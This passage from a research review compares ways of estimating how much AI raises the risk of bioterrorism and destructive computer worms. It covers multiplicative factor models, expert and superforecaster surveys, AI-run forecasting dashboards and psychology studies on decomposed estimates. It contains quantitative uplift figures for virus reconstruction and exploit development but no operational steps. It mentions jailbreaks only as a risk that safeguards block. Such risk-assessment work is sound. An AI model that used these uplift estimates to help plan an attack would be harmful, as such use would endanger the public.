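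In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI systems could complete alone had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would become about eight times as long in the 14 months after October 2025, when Barrett and colleagues ran their last simulations. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed well above that trend.

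The column for solved benchmarks also sets an upper limit on the estimates, because the model gives the same estimate for every system that can solve the hardest tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, describes how this kind of limit misled people who compared GPT-5.5 with the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was much better at developing ways to exploit software flaws, but scores on many of the benchmarks first used for the comparison were nearly at the maximum and did not show the difference.

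## The case for simpler or differently structured models

Each specialist who worked on SaferAI's ransomware scenario had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. Some researchers agree that analysts should trace how a capability leads to harm, but doubt that anyone can estimate so many numbers well. They use fewer factors, cruder scales or a different kind of diagram.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, argue for short formulas. They expect simple models to predict about as well as complex ones, or better, when data are sparse, though splitting a risk helps when the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Readers of a simple model can see which assumption drives the result and substitute their own. An analyst who chooses more numbers also has more chances to steer the result, even unintentionally. If each factor is set 20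 per cent too high, the product of three factors is 73 per cent too high, and the product of ten is about six times its correct value.

The factors may also depend on one another. For example, an AI system that writes good malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A model with n factors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be related. Jackson and colleagues count 10 pairs in a model with five factors and 45 in a model with ten, and nobody has data on 45 such relationships.

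A short formula leaves the underlying uncertainty in place. An expert who gives a single number for "success in the laboratory" still has to consider everything that could go wrong there, but readers cannot see that reasoning.

### Six factors for bioterrorism

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Righetti (2025) asks how much a particular test result would raise the risk of an epidemic. The report covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus, not states or larger organisations.

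In the main scenario, a controlled trial shows that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, from 1 to 11 per cent. A second study shows that AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Righetti assumes that the developer has not yet added any safeguards, and multiplies six factors:

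expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given level of education who could afford the equipment.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection by the police.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths.
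- D is the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

The first four factors differ between three groups of people. Where AI changes a value, the table shows it before and after.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Success outside the laboratory (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
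| Would try in a year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Successful releases per year (product) | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0003 → 0.0104 |

Some of Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who would be caught, but the report's definition and totals fit only if that row is the share who succeed.

Adding up the last row gives 0.0079 releases a year without the AI system and 0.0568 with it. A release becomes an epidemic 20 per cent of the time, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16 to 1.14 per cent. Righetti ran 100,000 Monte Carlo simulations and got almost the same figures:

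| | Without the AI system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals. The difference of 12,000 deaths a year is worth about $100 billion at the value the US government places on a life. If AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus, the figures would rise to 1.3 per cent and 52,000 deaths.

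The death figures are medians of the simulated results, though the report calls them expected deaths. Multiplying the central estimates, using 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, gives about 3,900 and 28,400 deaths instead. The average of the simulated results is probably higher still. If those results roughly follow a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail, an interval this wide implies an average about four times the median.

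The formula can be used to check how much of the increase comes from the trial result. Changing only the science graduates' laboratory success rate, from 1 to 11 per cent, raises the yearly chance of an epidemic to 0.47 per cent, which accounts for about a third of the full increase. The rest depends on Righetti's assumptions that AI would also double the success of biology PhDs, help people without science degrees, and make more people willing to try. These assumptions are reasonable, but no trial has tested them. The study of attack plans does not change any of the numbers, because Righetti assumes that another effect cancels out the benefit of better planning. People who need AI to succeed in the laboratory are probably less able on average, and so more likely to fail elsewhere.

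Ability and willingness also reinforce each other. In the simulations, yearly deaths stay below 10,000 when only the graduates' laboratory success is raised, to about 10 per cent, and below 33,000 when only their willingness is raised, to one in a million. Raising both pushes yearly deaths above 100,000. Willingness and the chance that a virus would spread are among the factors with the weakest evidence. The evidence is strongest for the number of people and the severity of epidemics.

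Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined medians were somewhat lower than the model's, with the yearly chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Their rough agreement with the model is weak support for it, because they had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before answering. The medians also hide wide disagreement among the reviewers. For some factors, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's.

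### Three factors for computer worms

Halstead and Righetti apply an even shorter formula to worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. They consider only worms that destroy or lock up data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya. They estimate that in 2017 WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

They justify the short formula by arguing that one difficult step holds most attackers back. That step is getting what they call an elite exploit, a way to take control of widely used software without any action by its users. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. The attackers used them within two months of the leak, which suggests that the remaining steps were much easier.

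Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes by skill. For each class i, they multiply the probability that its members are able to launch such a worm by the probability that at least one is willing. They then combine the classes as an OR gate:

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

expected damage = [1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)] × damage per attack

In an invented example, there are two classes of attacker. State hackers are able to launch a worm with probability 0.9 and willing with probability 0.05, so they attack with probability 0.045. Moderately skilled hackers are able with probability 0.02 and willing with probability 0.6, so they attack with probability 0.012. The chance of an attack from either class is 1 − (0.955 × 0.988), or 5.6 per cent. If AI raises the probability that moderately skilled hackers are able to launch a worm to 0.25, the chance of an attack rises to 18.8 per cent. If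 an attack does $10 billion of damage, the expected damage rises from about $0.6 billion to $1.9 billion a year.

In the real study, the AI advance lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the advance would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm, if the AI system had no safeguards and anyone could download it. They do not count later worms, because the first could prompt either better defences or imitators. They also assume no benefit to defenders, although software companies could use the same AI to find and fix flaws.

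The formula can mislead because it has no separate factor for the number of attackers. Suppose ten moderately skilled hackers are willing to attack, and each independently has a 25 per cent chance of being able to. The chance that at least one is able is 94 per cent, but an analyst who entered 0.25 as the capability of the class would put it at 25 per cent. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate factor might have been better.

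The scenario may already be close to reality. In the survey behind the estimates, which ended in January 2026, the typical respondent expected AI to reach this level around 2030. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, which produced working exploits 181 times in tests on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a freely available system as capable as Mythos would meet their definition.

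### Broad bands for many hazards

Each of these models covers one danger that the researchers chose in advance. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider search. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and ask what harm each could make possible. They also work backwards from the parts of society that could be harmed. They then assign a severity level and a likelihood level to each scenario they find.

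For misuse, the likelihood has three factors:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

Wisakanto and colleagues ask for bands that span orders of magnitude, such as "between 1 and 10 per cent", instead of exact probabilities. They argue that the data on new AI systems are too scarce to support anything more precise.

Even these broad bands can give a false impression of precision. Suppose an assessor puts the first factor between 10 and 100 per cent, the second between 1 and 10 per cent, and the third between 0.1 and 1 per cent. The product could then be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. To report the product as a single tenfold band, the assessor must narrow this range by judgement.

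Bands can also hide changes that matter. If one band runs from 0.1 to 1 per cent and the next from 1 to 10 per cent, Righetti's sevenfold rise, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent, moves the risk up a band, but the reviewers' sixfold rise, from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, does not. The method therefore suits absolute risk better than uplift.

Assessors end with a report card for the whole AI system. The card shows the highest risk found in each group of capabilities or other features, according to the project's website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*. A group with twenty independent scenarios, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring, would therefore get the same mark as a group with one such scenario, though the chance that at least one of the twenty occurs is about 2 per cent. According to the website, users should read the card together with the full list of scenarios, which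 would show the difference.

### What an attack costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measure how much effort AI could save an attacker at each phase of an attack, rather than estimating the probability of harm. They argue that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of attacks that used to need scarce experts and months of work.

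The researchers first studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack. To find the expensive phases, they asked ten security experts at Google what it would take to repeat thirteen famous attacks without AI. The experts estimated the days of work and other expenses, and the researchers priced the work at $500,000 a year. They called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

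| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack tools | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Researching the target | 19% | 7 |
| Carrying out the final aim, such as stealing data | 18% | 5 |
| Exploiting a flaw | 10% | 4 |
| Delivering the attack | 8% | 4 |
| Controlling the victim's machines remotely | 6% | 3 |
| Installing malicious programs | 3% | 2 |

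The saving on a whole attack is a weighted sum:

share of cost saved = Σ (wᵢ × rᵢ)

Here wᵢ is phase i's share of the total cost, and rᵢ is the fraction of that phase's cost that AI removes. On the averages above, an AI system that halved the cost of preparing the tools would cut the total cost by 18 per cent, about as much as a system that made the last three phases in the table free.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges that matched the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. The result is dated, but the pattern shows why the weights matter. The model did best at avoiding detection, where it succeeded 40 per cent of the time. This skill mostly helps with installing programs and controlling machines, which together make up less than a tenth of the average cost. The model succeeded only 6 per cent of the time at exploiting flaws.

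The harm from a cost saving depends partly on whether it makes attacks profitable. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 and brings in $90,000 on average. A saving of 18 per cent turns the loss into a profit of $8,000, and criminals who had stayed away may begin to attack. If the attack costs $300,000, it still loses money after the same saving. To estimate expected harm from costs, an analyst would need to know how many attackers are close to breaking even, which Rodriguez and colleagues do not estimate. Their cost figures are also for a typical security expert at Google. An amateur might be unable to do the same work at any price, so AI could help amateurs far more than the saving suggests.

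### A network that includes defences

The fourth design starts from a limit that a regulator has chosen. Jackson and colleagues summarise this design, which Jackson and other researchers proposed in earlier work on cyber threats. The analyst draws a Bayesian network of everything, including defences, that affects whether AI pushes the risk past the limit, rather than following one attack step by step. The network gives the probability that the risk has crossed the limit. A high enough probability triggers a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

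A very small network, with invented numbers, might look like this:

AI system's skill at phishing → yearly losses exceed the limit ← strength of companies' defences

The analyst needs the probability of exceeding the limit for every combination of the two causes:

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 10% | 2% |
| High skill | 50% | 10% |

Suppose the analyst thinks that high skill has a probability of 0.4 and strong defences a probability of 0.5. The chance of exceeding the limit is then:

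0.4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) + 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.156

If a test shows that the system is highly skilled, the probability that losses exceed the limit rises from 15.6 to 30 per cent. If companies then strengthen their defences, it falls to 10 per cent. A regulator who will tolerate a 15 per cent chance could therefore allow the system on condition that companies strengthen their defences first. The six-step models cannot produce this result as they stand, because SaferAI left out any response by defenders. The same network can also be used to infer the system's skill from the losses. If losses exceed the limit before anyone has tested the system, the probability that it is highly skilled rises from 40 to 77 per cent.

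The arrows in a network cannot form a loop, however, so a standard network cannot show attackers adapting to defences built in response to earlier attacks. Analysts can address this by repeating the variables for each month, but every copy needs more probabilities, and data are already scarce. A yes-or-no limit also discards information. If the limit is $1 billion, losses of $1.1 billion and $100 billion count the same.

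### Why the workshop wanted several models

The four designs produce different kinds of answer, and each suits a different decision.

| Design | Output | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti; Halstead and Righetti | Yearly probability and expected harm | How much would this test result add to one known danger? |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | A broad band for each of many hazards | Which dangers need a closer look? |
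| Rodriguez and colleagues | Cost saved at each phase of an attack | Which phases should testers and defenders concentrate on? |
| Bayesian network | Probability that risk exceeds a limit | Should a safeguard or a pause take effect? |

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, who increasingly agreed that the field will need several models. One reason is that different decisions need different models. A regulator enforcing a limit needs a model that is clear about what happens near the limit, and should prefer overestimates to underestimates. Someone comparing two safeguards needs a model that gets the causes right, but may need only a rough estimate of the total risk. Most current models cover only a few of the many scenarios, so they probably understate the total. This makes them more useful for comparing safeguards than for showing that a system is safe.

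The other reason to build differently structured models is that nobody knows which model is right. If analysts model the same danger using different assumptions and get similar answers, those answers deserve more confidence. If the answers differ, the analysts learn which assumption matters. Models with different totals can still support a decision. One might estimate yearly damage at $40 million and another at $900 million, yet both might show that stronger login checks prevent more harm than staff training.

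Jackson and colleagues, who include developers of three competing designs, compare combining risk models to weather forecasting, where forecasters average several models and give more weight to those with a better record. AI risk models have no such record, so the weights would have to come from judgement. Averaging also requires models that answer the same question in the same units, which rules out averaging a cost saving of 18 per cent with a 30 per cent chance of exceeding a limit.

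Halstead and Righetti came closest to a real comparison. Besides using their formula, they asked experts and superforecasters directly about the total risk from worms in 2026. These are the median answers:

| Question | Group | Without the AI advance | With it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that costs at least $10 billion | Experts | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% | 3 |
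| Total damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

The ratios are similar, but the dollar amounts are harder to believe. Past worms suggest damage of roughly $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti rejected the baselines of $10 billion and $15 billion as implausible. A company deciding whether to test for elite exploits could reasonably act on a threefold increase, but a regulator with a limit set in dollars would have to choose between baselines that differ by a factor of ten or more. The agreement on ratios is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the answers came from the same small pool of respondents (about 20 per round), who had all read an earlier version of the report.

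## The case for forecasting the outcome directly

Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the total damage from worms, without requiring estimates for the individual steps of an attack. Some researchers would make this the main method. They ask experienced forecasters how likely a harmful outcome is, then ask again assuming that AI systems have some stated capability. Forecasters may think through the harm pathway in any way, or not at all, and report only the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and improve predictions, has done most of this work on AI.

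### Unlisted routes and track records

A step-by-step model covers only the routes to harm that its builders list. A forecaster can instead start from how often the outcome has happened. If some kind of disaster struck three times in the past hundred years, a starting estimate of 3 per cent a year covers every route that led to those disasters, even routes that no analyst would have listed. The forecaster then adjusts the estimate for what has changed since.

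This advantage is smaller for routes to harm that AI opens for the first time, because past data doesn't include them. A forecaster has to imagine these routes, as a modeller does, or raise the estimate by intuition to allow for them.

The other argument is that some people have shown that they predict well. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half specialists. They made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group and could then revise them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the results as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, because the participants had good records, access to expertise and incentives to do well. Even so, the superforecasters and the specialists disagreed substantially, so the estimate depends on which group the organisers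 ask.

### The 2025 biorisk study

In July 2025 the institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which it called the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might help people use biological weapons. The survey covered 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Of the specialists, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 per cent had a doctorate. The institute had invited about 1,500 experts, and only 3 per cent took part. Those willing to spend many hours on the survey may worry about the subject more than their colleagues do.

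The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then considered 13 capabilities, and estimated the same risk on the assumption that tests in early 2026 showed AI had reached each one. One of these was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these medians for the specialists:

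| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Some other capabilities raised the risk by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers. Under the package of safeguards, developers would keep the most advanced models' weights private and block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together they would remove 0.85 of the added 0.95 percentage points, or about nine tenths.

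The second figure is higher than the third, which is odd because a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza sounds more dangerous than one in which AI does well on a troubleshooting test. The specialists may have taken the test result as a sign of much broader abilities, including the ability to help skilled attackers. People may also be unable to tell such small probabilities apart reliably.

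The participants badly misjudged when AI would reach these capabilities. The median respondent expected it to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, which was giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

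This error affects the 0.3 per cent as well. An overall forecast cannot be lower than the chance of the condition multiplied by the risk if the condition holds. Anyone who answered 0.3 per cent overall and 1.5 per cent given the test result must therefore have thought the result had at most a 20 per cent chance of arriving in time (0.3 ÷ 1.5). That person should have moved to about 1.5 per cent on learning that it had arrived. But when the institute later put nearly the same question to a panel of 77 people, the median was still 0.3 per cent. Some of them may not have heard about o3. People may also overestimate how much a piece of news would change their minds.

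### Predicting a laboratory trial

The later survey also tested the forecasters against a known result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of an uplift trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI systems from mid-2025. The table shows the predicted and actual shares of novices who completed all three core tasks.

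| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, but even they expected AI to double the success rate, whereas the trial found no significant difference. The groups of forecasters were small, so their ranking is uncertain. Forecasters in the 2025 study underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, while those in this trial overestimated how much it would help people in the laboratory.

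Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the result and answered again. Their median forecast of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent; 26 people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. This question was broader than Righetti's bioterrorism model because it covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The respondents also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer AI systems, in which 25 per cent of people with AI succeeded and 5 per cent of those without it. Their median forecast in that case was 0.7 per cent. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, which is plausible because an attacker faces many other obstacles.

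Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold gap. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then respondents had seen one another's forecasts, so their closer agreement does not necessarily mean they were more accurate.

### Turning two forecasts into an uplift

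Subtracting one conditional forecast from another gives an estimate of uplift. With H for the harm and C for the capability:

uplift = P(H given C) − P(H given not C)

The specialists' medians for the virology test differ by 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 percentage points. If each epidemic kills the minimum of 100,000 people, that difference amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year. The subtraction slightly understates the uplift, because the 0.3 per cent already includes some chance that AI reaches the capability. If an expert put that chance at 10 per cent, the risk without the capability would be (0.3 − 0.1 × 1.5) ÷ 0.9, or 0.17 per cent, and the uplift would be 1.33 points.

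A larger problem is that the capability may not cause the difference at all. Suppose AI progress over the next few years is equally likely to be fast or slow. Fast progress also brings other dangers, such as better tools for designing viruses.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI reaches the capability | 80% | 20% |
| Yearly risk without the capability | 0.9% | 0.1% |
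| Yearly risk with the capability | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The capability adds 0.2 percentage points in either case. But a forecaster who learns that AI has reached it also learns that progress is probably fast, with a probability of 80 per cent instead of 50:

P(H given C) = 0.8 × 1.1% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 0.94%

P(H given not C) = 0.2 × 0.9% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.26%

The difference is 0.68 points, more than three times the true effect. The same problem can make a safeguard look useless. If governments are likely to require DNA screening only after a narrowly averted attack, a forecaster told to assume that screening is law will also infer that attackers are active.

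To isolate the effect, the forecaster has to keep the odds of fast and slow progress at 50 per cent in both calculations. This gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 points. Jackson and colleagues point to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a general method for predicting the effects of a deliberate intervention. To use it, the forecaster must state which other features of the world matter and how they are connected, which makes part of the pathway explicit again.

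A health ministry deciding how much vaccine to stockpile after seeing the test result needs the 0.94 per cent, because everything it can learn about the world from the result is relevant. A developer deciding whether to release a model with the capability needs the 0.2 points.

### Forecasts by AI systems

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI systems forecast catastrophes. These systems estimate the outcome itself, whereas SaferAI used AI systems to estimate single steps. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The project page,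 *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), explains that each model searches the web every week, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts.

AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. The table compares the forecasts of 10 September with the answers that human experts gave to similar questions in May and June.

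| | AI-caused, AIRO | AI-caused, experts | Any cause, AIRO | Any cause, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The four models' forecasts of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5 per cent (Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6 per cent. The other two forecasts must therefore both have been at least 4.5 per cent, so Opus 5's was well below the rest and close to the human experts'.

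The dashboard also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. An outcome can reach the thresholds for these harms through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage, so the forecasts cover more than deaths. One threshold, for example, is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

AIRO also includes conditional forecasts, in which each model predicts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risks again assuming a higher or lower score than expected. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own predictions, their forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47 per cent to about 0.67 per cent. An unexpectedly high score would also be a sign of heavier investment and faster progress to come, so the increase can't be attributed to uplift alone.

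### The record of AI forecasters

The evidence for trusting these systems comes from ordinary questions. ForecastBench, the institute's public test, draws its questions from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction markets and similar sites. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best language model in October 2025. By July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

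Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The company notes that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Dominus (2026) found that none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants had reliably beaten market prices by August, though the superforecasters' median had not either.

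The complaint about old human forecasts doesn't apply to a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, where people and bots compete in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. Most of the leading systems are specialised, however, while AIRO uses general-purpose models. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised ones.

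### Rare catastrophes and the choice of safeguards

Skill at forecasting common questions may not carry over to catastrophes, because there is usually no well-informed market price to consult and no past case that closely resembles the one being forecast. Alexander thinks the next task is to learn how much AI forecasters' accuracy declines on less conventional questions, starting with conditional ones.

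Ordinary scoring methods also barely penalise errors in small probabilities. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. In a year without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3 per cent scores 0.003², or 0.000009, and a forecast of 1.5 per cent scores 0.015², or 0.000225. The forecasts differ by a factor of five, but the scores differ by only about 0.0002. GPT-4.5's average on ForecastBench was 0.101, so a forecaster could be consistently wrong about rare events and still have an excellent average. Waiting for more results does not help much either, because if the true yearly risk is 1.5 per cent, there is still a 22 per cent chance of a century without an epidemic.

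In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers of the existential risk tournament propose to test long-range forecasting indirectly, by checking whether the people who were most accurate about 2024 are also the most accurate about 2030 and 2050. A strong correlation would justify more trust in long-range forecasts, but most of the questions will be about events more common than a catastrophe.

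An overall risk estimate on its own is also a poor guide to which safeguard to strengthen. Two forecasters might both put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.5 per cent, one because terrorists could order DNA by post and the other because they could grow a virus from a natural sample. The average of their forecasts is 1.5 per cent whichever of them is right, but screening DNA orders would help a great deal if the first is right and hardly at all if the second is.

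Forecasters can get round this by estimating the risk with each safeguard in place. The biorisk study did so for its package, and the estimated risk fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, but we cannot tell from this how much of the benefit comes from blocking jailbreaks and how much from screening. Covering every combination of five safeguards would take 32 forecasts for each outcome. AI systems could supply all 32 because they do not tire, and the institute has already published preliminary AIRO forecasts for different policies. A government that doubted one of those figures could examine only the model's short rationale, not estimates for the individual steps.

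## Whether splitting a pathway improves the estimate

An estimate built from separate steps is easier to examine than a single forecast, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. Psychologists have compared the two approaches since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to estimate everyday quantities with known values.

### Experiments with known answers

For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through advertisements in a university newspaper and asked them to estimate ten quantities. They randomly assigned some people to guess each quantity directly, and the others to estimate parts that multiply to give it. They scored each answer by its error ratio, so an estimate of twice the true value and an estimate of half of it both score 2.

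| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error ratio, direct guess | Error ratio, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
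| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on large quantities as "approximately a 20-fold improvement", but this figure is the median difference between the two error ratios. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about four times. They also reanalysed two earlier studies, in which splitting had helped with all nine of the large, uncertain quantities and had made little overall difference to the other six.

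Splitting an estimate helps when people can judge the parts better than the whole. In the Argentina question, they disagreed as much about each part as about the total, so multiplying the parts only compounded their errors. Errors in the same direction distort the result most, and *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later handbook chapter, repeats the warning that multiplication is especially sensitive to them.

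These results offer some support for splitting a yearly loss from ransomware into attackers, attempts, success rate and cost. The total is hundreds of millions of dollars, which few people can judge directly, and records exist for some of the parts. The case for splitting the success rate again, into nine or more steps, is weaker, because a rate of 6 per cent is not extreme and experts may know no more about each step than about the whole attack. The experiments also tested ordinary people on known quantities, rather than specialists on a chain of future events.

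Splitting did little to correct overconfidence. People who guessed directly expected 39 per cent of their answers to fall within 10 per cent of the true value, but 11 per cent did. Those who worked from parts expected 33 per cent to, but 9 per cent did.

### Longer lists and higher estimates

Psychologists have also studied the effect of describing an event as a list of possibilities, which they call unpacking. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probability of two named illnesses and of "none of the above". The other half saw the same list with three more illnesses named. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50 per cent. The second group gave the three extra illnesses and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent, although both descriptions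 cover the same cases.

In another experiment, 52 doctors considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 164 per cent. The average for each outcome was also above its frequency in published studies, so drawing attention to a possibility can make people overestimate its probability.

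Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind. More detail does not always raise the estimate. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, by Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, reports that listing typical examples made no difference and listing unusual ones lowered the estimate. *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, describes conditions in which estimates for all possible outcomes add up to less than 100 per cent.

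These experiments are relevant to the parts of a risk model that list alternatives, such as the different ways into a network. An analyst who asks experts about six ways in will often get a higher total than one who asks about "any way in". The higher total may be more accurate, because the list reminded experts of ways in they had overlooked, or it may be inflated.

### When steps share a cause

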